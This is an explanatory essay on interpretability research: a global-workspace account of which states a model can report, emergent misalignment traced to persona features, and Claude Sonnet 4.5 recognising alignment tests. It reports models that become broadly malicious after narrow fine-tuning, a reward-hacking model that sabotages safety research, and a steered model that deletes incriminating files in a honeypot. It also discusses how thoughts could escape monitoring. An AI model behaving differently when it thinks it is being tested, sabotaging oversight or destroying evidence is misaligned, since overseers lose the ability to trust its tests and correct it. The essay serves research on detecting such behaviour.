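In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which proposes an account of which internal states a model can report. The account is based on global workspace theory, from neuroscience. In this theory, many specialised processes in the brain run separately, and a small shared store makes selected information available to all of them. People can report what is in the store, and reason with it, but not most of what happens outside it.

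The team looked for something similar with a tool it calls the Jacobian lens. For each word w in the model's vocabulary, the lens gives a direction at each layer:

v_w = row w of U × J, where J is the average of ∂h/∂x

Here x is an activation at that layer, h is the resulting activation at the last layer, at the same token or a later one, and U turns final activations into a score for every word. J measures how a small change in x affects what the model goes on to write. The team averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts because, on a single prompt, a concept might affect the output for a reason peculiar to that prompt. If a direction promotes "spider" on average, the model can use it to produce "spider" when the word is relevant.

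Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that such small combinations can produce. The J-space accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

The main test swaps one concept for another in the model's activations. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the J-space although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. If an activation has 5 units along "spider" and none along "ant", the swap changes it to none along "spider" and 5 along "ant", leaving the rest unchanged. The model then answers 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swaps like this produced the answer matching the new concept 70% of the time.

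The same method can change what the model reports. When the team asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, Claude chose soccer, but after a swap it named rugby. To test whether other representations of a concept could also drive the report, the team built concept directions much as Lindsey had done and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part at equal strength. When the team held the J-space fixed, swapping the outside part had no effect.

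They also repeated the insertion experiment. When they added the "lightning" direction to the user's message, the model reported a thought about lightning, but only at the point where it had to name one. In another test, they inserted nothing and wrote the start of the reply themselves, so that the model was already claiming to have noticed a thought. Its most likely next word was "elephant", which had already been prominent in the J-space while the model was reading the question. The report of an insertion was false, but the word did reflect something in the model's activations. Some of the "apples" in Lederman and Mahowald's experiments might have a similar origin, though nobody seems to have checked.

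### Information a model uses but doesn't report

The most useful result for judging self-reports comes from an experiment on line lengths. Claude can continue a passage with line breaks at about the right width, which requires tracking the number of characters in each line. Researchers gave it the same passage with three different tasks, each time replacing any number in the forties in the J-space with the corresponding number in the sixties.

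| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | Lines break at the right width | No change |
| Give the line length | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of the line length | "F" | "S" |

No numbers appeared in the J-space during the first task. They appeared only when a question required the model to state the length or do something further with it. So a model can routinely use information that isn't in a form it can report, and a question can bring that information into a reportable form.

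This may explain why Claude says it carried the 1. If its two paths for addition are as routine as its line breaks, the model may have nothing it can report when someone asks how it added, and may describe the textbook method instead. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, suggest something similar in a commentary on the paper and cite the addition result. They compare it with experiments in which people confidently give fictitious reasons for their choices, but say the parallel isn't yet well documented. Longer calculations may work differently. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 had 21, then 42, then 49 in its J-space, in the order a person would give them.

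In another test, the team removed the ten most active J-space directions at every token, not counting those for words the model was about to write. Claude could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but under the strongest version of the removal it failed nearly all questions that required an unwritten intermediate step. On school mathematics problems, it did much better when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, apparently because the written steps replaced work otherwise done in the J-space. That is a reason to take written reasoning more seriously on hard problems, where the model needs the text to get the answer, than on easy ones such as 36 + 59.

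The team also tested whether changing what a model would say about its conduct changed the conduct itself. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give principled reflections if someone interrupted a task, then tested it without interruptions. On transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug, the model's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised it back to 0.22. On role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, a similar removal reversed only part of the improvement.

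### The first reactions

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects three outside responses that Anthropic invited and published. Because Anthropic chose the commentators and showed them drafts, the collection is poor evidence of what the whole field thinks, but it contains real criticism.

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and two colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, separate three claims. They find strong evidence for the weakest, that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form one connected system, with shared rules for what enters it and what it affects. They see signs of this but aren't convinced, because the lens selects directions for their influence on the output. It isn't very surprising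 that those directions also have wide effects elsewhere, and each might have them by a different route. The strongest claim is that the system fully matches the workspace theory, including separate specialised modules, which Gurnee and colleagues themselves say they haven't shown.

Nanda accepts that models have a kind of working memory and that the lens gives a rough view of it. He and two junior researchers tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swaps changed the model's reports, though weakly, and the tests with several languages succeeded. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which he thinks may be because the team made mistakes or because the model was weaker.

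His result for questions with an unspoken middle step was more awkward. On Qwen, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. This may be because the directions for "France" and "Paris" are related, so swapping France for another country also swaps in part of the direction for that country's capital. Gurnee and colleagues had tested for this in Claude and found that swaps of the middle step took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. That is hard to explain if swapping the middle step works only by partly swapping the answer, so the objection is weaker for Claude than for Qwen.

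Astral Codex Ten raised the concern that if developers penalise a model for bad thoughts that show up in the J-space, training may move those thoughts to the much larger part of the activations that the lens doesn't read. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that watching the J-space is enough to catch a misaligned model, because behaviour that has become routine might bypass it, as line breaking does. The lens also identifies only concepts that can be expressed as single tokens.

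The commentators disagree about consciousness, mostly for reasons that predate the experiments. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is the same as having it in such a workspace. Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain whether the models have any experiences, and Nanda says the paper didn't change his view much.

"These results were not what we or the Anthropic team expected," write Butlin and colleagues, while Nanda already suspected that models have such a workspace. Both are recalling their earlier expectations. The workspace claim has had only a few months of scrutiny and one partial replication, by a commentator, so it is too recent to count as a changed belief.

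### Which reports deserve trust

The experiments support a model's reports of what it is representing more than its reports of how it reached an answer. When researchers changed Claude's representation of the sport it was thinking of, its answer changed too, but its account of how it did addition described steps it hadn't taken. Neither kind of report is reliable enough to use without a check. A model's denial is even weaker evidence, since Opus 4.1 failed to detect most of the concepts researchers inserted.

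Lindsey's insertion trials tested whether a model can detect its internal states, but none gave it a reason to lie about them. A model that can detect a state can also decline to mention it, and better introspection might help it choose what to leave out. A developer who asks a model about a hidden goal would need the model to be honest as well as able to detect the goal.

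## Persona features as an explanation of emergent misalignment

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by following up a model's report about itself. In late 2024, Owain Evans's group at Truthful AI was testing whether models can describe habits they learned through fine-tuning. One of its models had learned to write code with security flaws. Evans told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the team asked this model to rate its own alignment from 0 to 100, and it gave itself a low score compared with the original GPT-4o. To see whether the model really was misaligned, team member Jan Betley asked it open questions, such as whom it would invite to dinner, and some of the answers named leading Nazis. Evans was sceptical at first because the fine-tuning might simply have broken the model.

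The team discovered emergent misalignment without examining any activations. OpenAI published evidence from inside the model about four months after the discovery became public, so the surprising result and its explanation came from different kinds of research.

### Bad code and bad character

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported the result in *Emergent Misalignment*. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) extended it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*). The fine-tuning data was 6,000 coding requests, each answered with vulnerable code and no comment or warning. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests.

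The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. It said that AIs should enslave humans, and it advised a user who'd had enough of their husband to consider hiring a hitman. The same training made GPT-4.1, a newer model, give misaligned answers about half the time.

The researchers then varied the training data to find out what caused this.

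| Fine-tuning data | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|
| Insecure code the user didn't ask for | Yes |
| Secure code | Almost none |
| Insecure code the user asked for, such as for a security class | Almost none |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | Very little |
| Number sequences featuring 666, 911 and similar numbers | Yes, mainly when the question resembles the training data |

When the user asks for insecure code, only the request differs from the original data. The assistant's answers are the same, so the flawed code alone can't explain emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the assistant's apparent intent. Someone who gives a novice dangerous code without warning is probably malicious, unlike someone who writes it for a class.

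### What researchers expected

Unlike the other cases, this discovery comes with a record of what outsiders expected. Before publishing, Evans's team gave researchers who didn't know the results a long list of possible outcomes and asked them to judge how surprising each would be. The list mixed the real outcomes with other plausible ones. According to Evans's announcement, reproduced in the 2025 blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

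The respondents hadn't seen the results, so hindsight couldn't influence their answers. When a reader said the result seemed fairly straightforward, Evans replied that researchers who hadn't seen it did not expect it. The reader accepted this and said he disagreed with those researchers.

The survey is less informative about how wrong people were. Evans gave no figures when he described it to AXRP, and he called it "a little survey" in a 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Ratings of surprise are also weaker evidence than probabilities, because a respondent might be startled by an answer that praises Hitler without thinking it much less likely than the duller items on the list.

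One commenter on an alignment forum wrote that he would have predicted something like emergent misalignment five years earlier, since he had always assumed that training would generalise in many crazy ways. Another user replied that the details were new, because people had feared a complex, alien sort of misalignment and these models behaved like cartoon villains. The first commenter thought this was the wrong lesson. He expected the next strange generalisation to look different, and thought the main lesson was how little anyone can predict.

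He may be right about the lesson, but this result gives little support to the theory that training can generalise in any number of ways. Almost any result would have fitted that theory, including a model that wrote bad code and stayed polite. He had no specific expectation that the result could contradict, and he was recalling his earlier view after seeing it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, wrote at the time that he "wouldn't have called this outcome". He saw it as possibly the best AI news of 2025 up to then. He reasoned that if training a model to write bad code makes it bad in general, then its good qualities are tied together too, and future systems might stay well-behaved for longer than he had thought. He added that this was extremely speculative and didn't change how he expects things to end.

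*Nature*'s referees also disagreed about whether the result was surprising, according to the published *Peer Review File*. One called the jump from insecure code to misanthropy "very surprising". Another argued that training on a narrow dataset could be expected to make a model unlearn refusal everywhere, because Arditi and colleagues had already shown that a single direction controls refusal.

The experiments are evidence against this second argument. The model trained to comply with harmful requests no longer refused them but seldom gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. The model trained on insecure code did give malicious answers but still refused most harmful requests, so its training had changed something other than refusal.

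### How large the effect is

The 20% figure comes from questions the team selected. On a larger set of preregistered questions, the rate for GPT-4o was about 6%. A critic commenting on the forum post *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) called this rate indistinguishable from the 5.2% rate of the model trained to comply with harmful requests.

Betley and colleagues told the referees that they had included the registered questions to show that the effect wasn't an artefact of the first eight, and that its existence mattered more than its exact size. They added that GPT-4.1 scored much higher on the registered questions. The GPT-4.1 result makes it hard to dismiss the effect as noise, but it leaves the critic's comparison for GPT-4o unanswered.

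Turner and colleagues later produced far clearer emergent misalignment by fine-tuning open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Their best models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 67% for the open model trained on insecure code. They found the effect in models with as few as 500 million parameters. They could also produce it by training a single rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that in this case moves the model's activations along one direction.

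The critic objected that these new datasets resemble the test, because both consist of advice. The team replied that recommending the wrong vitamin is very different from suggesting that somebody start a pyramid scheme or murder their husband. About 90% of the misaligned answers from the models trained on sports advice weren't about sport. So the generalisation is real, though its breadth depends on whether one counts "bad advice" as a single topic. The critic also fairly pointed out that training on bad code leads to bad advice much less reliably than training on other bad advice does.

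### Comparing GPT-4o before and after

None of this explained why the models changed. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues worked at OpenAI, so they could study GPT-4o's internals for *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They reproduced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on insecure code and on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They then used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million latents to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. They had trained the SAE on GPT-4o's activations from ordinary pre-training text, because they suspected that the relevant representations form during pre-training.

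1. They ran both versions of the model on 44 prompts that might draw out misaligned answers. For each latent i, they calculated Δᵢ = (average activation after fine-tuning) − (average activation before).
2. They ranked the latents by Δᵢ, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these 1,000 latents in turn. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
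4. They checked that subtracting each of the ten from misaligned models reduced the misalignment, and read the texts on which each latent was most active.

The third step is needed because fine-tuning changes many things that have nothing to do with malice. If the fine-tuned model writes shorter sentences, for example, a latent for short sentences will rise. The researchers numbered the latents by their rank in the second step, and the ten that remained after the third had numbers from 10 to 573. Simply picking the ten latents that had changed most would have found at most one of them.

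Latent 10 had the strongest influence on misalignment. In pre-training text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chat transcripts it responded to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character. The team named it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed much of their misalignment. The change in this latent alone also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

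Wang and colleagues propose that during pre-training, the model learns to write in the voices of many characters, some of them unpleasant. On their account, fine-tuning on bad advice reinforces anything that makes bad advice more likely, including an unpleasant character. That character also affects the model's answers on unrelated topics, such as dinner guests and world government, so the model becomes unpleasant in general.

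Six of the other nine latents concern sarcasm or something similar, such as satirical bad advice or descriptions of "what not to do". This makes sense because people who write terrible advice at length on the internet are usually joking. Steering with the toxic persona latent led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm latents did increase factual errors. OpenAI's results look more like several latents that fine-tuning tends to activate together than the one "knob" for evil that Evans has spoken of.

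The latents also helped explain differences between models. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activated a latent for sarcasm in fiction more strongly than models trained on subtly wrong advice did, and they gave more absurd or satirical answers. The researchers call this evidence suggestive and say they have only a limited understanding of how the latents relate to behaviour.

### A warning before the behaviour appears

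The most practical claim is that the toxic persona latent can help detect misalignment early. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. But the latent was already clearly more active when only 5% were bad, when the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

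A developer who monitored this latent would therefore have had a sign of trouble when the ordinary test showed none. The latent was an early sign that training on more of the same material would cause misalignment, though the models trained with 5% bad examples didn't themselves go on to misbehave on the test.

Another result suggests that activity in the latent can warn of behaviour other than the kind used to find it. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona latent was more active than before. In other tests, the model was more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight.

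They also found that a small amount of further fine-tuning could undo the misalignment. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code removed all but one ambiguous misaligned answer. (A summary elsewhere in the paper gives 200 examples for complete suppression.) The same number of examples of good health advice reduced the misalignment rate to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so good advice from another field seems to suppress the misaligned persona without removing the insecure coding habit that brought it out.

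This remedy didn't come from studying the latents. Anyone who could fine-tune a model could have tried it, and when the first results came out, it occurred to Yudkowsky and others that good behaviour might generalise as readily as bad.

### The same features in open models

GPT-4o's weights are private, so outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's latents. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. It compared each misaligned model with a copy trained on good answers in the same subject, rather than with the original model. If training on any medical text raises the medical latents, this comparison cancels the rise.

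Most of the latents that changed had no obvious connection to alignment. The rest changed similarly in all four models. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, and latents for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. The researchers picked about 30 candidate latents per model by reading their descriptions, and a fifth of these caused misalignment when added to a well-behaved model.

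The latent with the strongest effect was in Gemma 3 27B and responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning produced at most 35% in any of the four models. This result was an outlier, and some of the steered answers included disclaimers that their cruel plans were hypothetical.

Vetter and colleagues tried 50 random latents from the same lists in each of three models to check whether steering with any latent would have the same effect. At their best settings, the random latents caused misaligned answers 0.06–0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the chosen latents. The averages for the chosen latents are low because most of those latents did nothing.

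Subtracting one latent reduced Gemma 2's misalignment to about 1%. But in Gemma 2 and Qwen, subtracting the latents that best caused misalignment failed to remove it across all three subjects. A latent can therefore be enough to make a model misaligned even if fine-tuning causes misalignment through a different one. Refusal has the same complication, since many directions can trigger it.

The researchers then investigated where these latents come from. The models' training data is secret, so they ran a million web documents from an open collection through the models and looked for those that most activated the latents. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful plans. This fits the persona explanation, but the method made such a result likely because the researchers had chosen latents whose descriptions mentioned things like manipulation and harmful content.

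In their last experiment, Vetter and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on villain stories would bring out the bad characters that models may have learned from such stories. It didn't do so reliably. But when they had a language model turn the same material into questions and answers, fine-tuning on those did cause misalignment, even in other models. So the form of the material matters as well as its subject. One possible reason is that villainous answers teach the model that the assistant is a villain, whereas stories only teach it what villains do. Vetter and colleagues don't claim to have shown this, and they leave open the possibility that something in machine-written phrasing is responsible.

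### Why a model doesn't just learn to write bad code

The persona explanation leaves open why the model becomes broadly misaligned, when it could fit the fine-tuning data equally well by writing insecure code and staying kind in every other way. Evans told 80,000 Hours that neural networks can learn such specific habits. He tentatively suggested that an assistant who is malicious only when writing Python would be a very strange personality that almost never appears in the training text, while people who are bad in many ways are common there.

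Suppose the model initially assigns a generally malicious character 100 times the probability of one that is malicious only in code, and both characters would write the insecure code equally often. By Bayes' rule, each insecure example multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the odds between them are still 100 to 1 after 6,000 examples.

Ordinary questions with kind answers would distinguish the two characters. If the generally malicious character answers kindly 60% of the time and the narrow one always does, ten such examples reduce the odds to 100 × 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 to 1, making the narrow one more likely. Evans similarly warned on AXRP that a developer who mixes good examples into a bad dataset might get a model that is malicious only when it writes code, which most alignment tests would miss because they use plain language.

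Fine-tuning isn't Bayesian updating, and the numbers are invented, but research on the training process points to the same conclusion. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) summarises a study in which researchers found separate directions for the narrow and general solutions. The general solution fitted the data with a lower loss and held up better when perturbed. This is a second-hand account, but if it's accurate, a narrow solution exists and training arrives at the general one instead.

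This is compatible with the persona explanation, though people sometimes present the two as rivals. The persona explanation describes what the general solution consists of, and this one describes why training reaches it. They would conflict only if the general solution were easier for a reason unrelated to characters. Vetter and colleagues mention one such proposal, based on superposition. It holds that fine-tuning data is more likely to cause misalignment when its features lie close to toxic features in activation space, because strengthening one partly strengthens the other. That could be true whether or not the toxic features belong to a persona.

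Other early explanations have fit the evidence less well. Several people, including Colin Fraser, suggested that the fine-tuning had made GPT-4o do whatever OpenAI had trained it not to do. Fraser proposed testing this on a model that had never had such training. Betley and colleagues later fine-tuned a base model, one trained only to predict text, and found misalignment there too. The test was awkward because the base model answered every question with code, so they had to embed the questions in a programming task. But Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on bad advice made a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version.

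*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes instead that fine-tuning broke the model's "superego". When its replication of the insecure-code model was asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the answer included making kindness mandatory and building "empathy centers". Such mixed behaviour is common in these models, and Evans describes them as switching between the old helpful persona and several bad ones. However, a missing filter doesn't easily explain the controls. OpenAI's version without safety training had fewer filters to begin with, yet it was misaligned only in a few narrow areas before it was trained on bad advice.

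These tests were all behavioural, and none used an SAE. They narrowed the possible explanations to those in which the model draws on something it learned in pre-training.

### Characters before 2025

People in alignment circles were familiar with the idea that language models play characters well before 2025. In 2022, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued in an essay that a model trained to predict text is best understood as a simulator, which can produce many characters without being any of them. On this view, a chat assistant is one character that later training has made the default. Others proposed that training a model to play a good character also makes the opposite character easier to bring out, an idea known as the "Waluigi effect" after a video-game villain.

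When Evans's team announced its result in February 2025, people immediately turned to these ideas to explain it. *On Emergent Misalignment* collects some of the reactions. The essayist Gwern asked whether this was finally hard evidence for a Waluigi effect. Roon, another pseudonymous commentator, was surprised that insecure code was enough to cause the misalignment, but not by the general phenomenon, since he thought chatbot personas clearly come from the characters available in pre-training. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked whether the model was adopting the most salient character that fitted the data, inverting its previous one, or doing something else.

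Evans offered the persona explanation as an intuition on AXRP, in an episode released shortly before OpenAI's paper. He said that fine-tuning could make insecure code more likely by making the assistant's persona more malicious.

The persona features didn't reverse anybody's stated view, and they mostly confirmed what people who thought of models as simulators already believed. They added a mechanism to an explanation that had only been plausible. One of *Nature*'s referees had written that the behavioural results were too weak to show that models learn misaligned personas, and had asked what happens to the activations, which fairly describes what was missing in early 2025. The features also partly answered Kokotajlo's question. The latents that became more active already responded to villains and satirists in ordinary text, which looks more like adopting available characters than inverting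 the assistant. Nobody in these early discussions seems to have predicted that so many of these latents would concern sarcasm.

In the *Nature* paper, Betley and colleagues still list the cause of emergent misalignment as an important open question. They treat shared features that drive many harmful behaviours as one hypothesis, supported by several studies.

Charbel-Raphaël's objection has some force here, because OpenAI's own paper contains evidence for personas that didn't require interpretability. Wang and colleagues also rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for giving bad answers. In its reasoning, the retrained model sometimes wrote that it was taking on another identity, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". Anyone with access to this reasoning could have reached the persona explanation by reading it, which is one of the methods Charbel-Raphaël recommended.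 But a model's stated reasons can be unfaithful, and GPT-4o doesn't write out any reasoning. The steering experiments also showed that turning the representation up or down changes the behaviour, which written reasoning alone can't show.

According to Betley and colleagues, other groups found directions that control emergent misalignment using methods other than SAEs. One of these groups was Soligo and colleagues, who worked with Nanda. The SAE also linked its directions to texts, so people could see what the directions represented. Wang and colleagues called the work "a positive update for us" on the usefulness of such methods, and said SAEs had got them further, faster, than simpler techniques. About three months earlier, Google DeepMind's team had explained why it was cutting back on SAEs. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, since Nanda also thought SAEs were good for suggesting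 what to look for.

### What developers can do with it

Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritise checking the data used near the end of training, and they propose monitoring persona latents as an early-warning system. Vetter and colleagues list several defences suggested by other researchers. Developers can mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data or ablate unwanted concepts during fine-tuning. They can also use "inoculation prompting", in which the training prompt asks for the bad behaviour, much as the user did in the security-class experiment, so that producing it implies less about the assistant's character. Of all these measures, only ablation and monitoring persona latents depend on looking inside the model.

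These recommendations and experiments are weaker evidence of influence than a company reporting that it had changed how it trains the models it sells. And if a developer started checking its data more carefully, the behavioural discovery alone would be enough to explain why.

Developers have reason to take the problem seriously. Evans told 80,000 Hours about a study in which Anthropic trained a model using something close to its normal training for coding, including some tasks the model could cheat on. The model learned to cheat and then became misaligned more broadly. When researchers had it work on a real codebase for safety research, it sometimes tried to sabotage the research. Evans also said that some of Anthropic's "helpful-only" models, which the company uses internally to measure dangerous abilities, had turned out somewhat misaligned without anyone intending it.

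OpenAI's study shows how interpretability might catch such cases under favourable conditions. The researchers already knew what the misbehaviour was, had prompts that brought it out, and compared the model before and after a brief round of training. When they set the 44 prompts aside and ranked latents only by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100 out of 2.1 million. To find out which of the hundred mattered, they would still have needed prompts on which the model misbehaved, and an auditor looking for a concealed objective may not have any.

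## Hidden objectives and awareness of being tested

OpenAI's researchers found the toxic persona latent partly by using prompts that made a model misbehave. Before releasing a model, developers run alignment tests, hoping that no prompt will make it misbehave. A model that passes may be well behaved, or it may have recognised the tests. Google DeepMind notes that people had theorised for years about models that act differently when tested, but had seen only minor signs of this before 2025.

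### A perfect score

Anthropic faced this problem in autumn 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model, describes 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong. In one, the model plays a company's AI assistant. It learns from emails that a compliance check will expose its own misconduct and that it could delete the evidence first. Sonnet 4.5 took a misaligned action in none of the 100 scenarios, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4, did so in about 11%.

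But in over 80% of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that it seemed to be in a test, which gave anyone who read the transcripts a reason to doubt the perfect score. Apollo Research, an outside tester that didn't look inside the model, also couldn't rule out that the model's low deception rates were partly due to its awareness of being tested (Fortune, 2025).

Counting only the runs in which the model doesn't mention a test is a simple remedy, but it leaves fewer than 20 honeypots. If the model misbehaved in 8% of such cases, there would still be about a 19% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 20 runs. The remedy also assumes that a model that doesn't mention a test hasn't noticed one. Anthropic wanted to know whether unspoken awareness affected behaviour too.

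The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and looked for latents that became more active between an early stage of post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, and the finished model. On the alignment tests, latents for things like fake content, fiction and machine-generated text were among the ten that rose most. For the honeypots, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests couldn't explain the rise. On ordinary documents, activations hardly changed.

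This doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 had become better at spotting tests. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked models directly whether they were being tested, Sonnet 4.5 wasn't especially good at telling. Anthropic concluded that the model could probably recognise tests early in post-training, and that later training made the recognition more prominent.

A method that uses only output probabilities gave similar evidence. The researchers exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4's probabilities and Sonnet 4.5's. If Sonnet 4 gives a word a probability of 1% and Sonnet 4.5 gives it 4%, the amplified model gives it about 16%, before rescaling. The amplified model mentioned tests more often and earlier, even in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 hadn't mentioned one. That suggests Sonnet 4.5 had some unspoken awareness of being tested, though amplification could also turn a faint suspicion that never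 affected Sonnet 4.5 into an explicit one.

### Subtracting "this is a test"

To find out whether awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, the researchers steered against it with 14 different directions. Ten were SAE latents, and each of the other four was the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They subtracted each direction in turn at every token, which pushes the model towards treating its situation as real.

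A single pair can be enough because the two sentences are nearly identical, so subtraction cancels almost everything except the contrast the researchers care about. They already knew which concept they wanted, so they didn't need a dictionary to find one. A large collection of tests and real situations would be harder to build. Google DeepMind points out that models can recognise text written by a language model, so they might still detect that generated "real" examples are fake.

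The disadvantage is that any quirk of the two sentences stays in the direction, since there are no other pairs to average it out. For example, one of the four pairs contrasts an AI in a simulated conversation with an AI in an ordinary one, but in the honeypots the model isn't in a conversation and only receives automated instructions.

Subtracting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. The table shows what happened to its behaviour on three sets of scenarios.

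| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14 results on the honeypots. Most directions gave 1–5% or nothing, and Anthropic had tuned the steering strength to make the effects as visible as possible. The figure shows that steering could produce misaligned behaviour, but it isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use.

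Google DeepMind, which used the case to argue for its change of strategy, reports that a direction from a single pair of prompts worked best. Its researchers say that when they worked on SAEs, they would have expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier. SAEs did better in a second experiment, in which another model played out longer scenarios with Sonnet 4.5. At least two directions increased several kinds of bad behaviour there, one from the latent for fake or suspicious content and one from the fictional and real prompts.

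### Did the steering cause the misbehaviour?

Steering strong enough to confuse a model might also make it careless, so Anthropic excluded garbled answers and steered with ten random latents, scaled to the same size as the chosen ones. The random latents reduced mentions of being tested by less than the chosen ones did, and they produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots.

This control is less exact for the directions taken from pairs of prompts, because the researchers didn't scale them to a standard size. If one of those directions produced the 8–9%, as Google DeepMind's account implies, the random latents don't fully rule out that it had this effect only because it was applied more strongly.

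A direction could also mix awareness of tests with something else, such as ethical behaviour. Subtracting the direction would then make the model less ethical even if awareness of tests had no effect on its behaviour. Anthropic can't exclude this, but none of the prompt pairs mentions good or bad conduct. The financial-crimes result is also some evidence against it, since a general loss of ethics should have shown up there too.

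The researchers also looked for an effect without steering. They ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each honeypot, because the final version mentioned tests so often that too few runs without a mention were left. In the runs that didn't mention a test, the activity of the test-related latents predicted good behavior only slightly better than chance. The most direct evidence that unspoken awareness affects behavior in ordinary runs is therefore weak.

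In one honeypot, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention being tested. With one of the prompt-pair directions subtracted, it deleted them. Anthropic takes this as a sign that unspoken awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal. But the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual even when models misbehave, so the steering may have damaged its reasoning.

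Some accounts of the result go further than the evidence. Google DeepMind described the model as "deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass". Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* suggested that the model had learned to avoid behaviour that safety researchers dislike. But Anthropic found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that had risen. When steered, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions and didn't pursue goals of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

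Awareness of being tested doesn't explain all of the improvement either. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argued that it wasn't the main cause, because scores also rose in tests that the model couldn't have told apart from real use. Anthropic's results fit this. Even under the most effective steering, the final version of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less on the honeypots than Sonnet 4 did. An earlier version was more sensitive to the same steering and sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4, so later training had improved something besides the model's awareness of tests.

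People already suspected from transcripts that the score was too good, much as Charbel-Raphaël would have expected. Steering added evidence that transcripts couldn't provide, about what the model might do in the same scenario if it were less suspicious of being tested. More convincing tests could provide similar evidence, and Anthropic wants those too. The result comes close to settling whether awareness of being tested was improving the model's score. On one set of tests it apparently was, by a modest amount.

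### Secrets that researchers planted

Nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would act if it were certain that no one was testing it, so researchers can't check whether steering produces that behavior. They can get around this by training a model to act differently in tests, as Hua describes in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, and then checking whether steering brings out that known difference.

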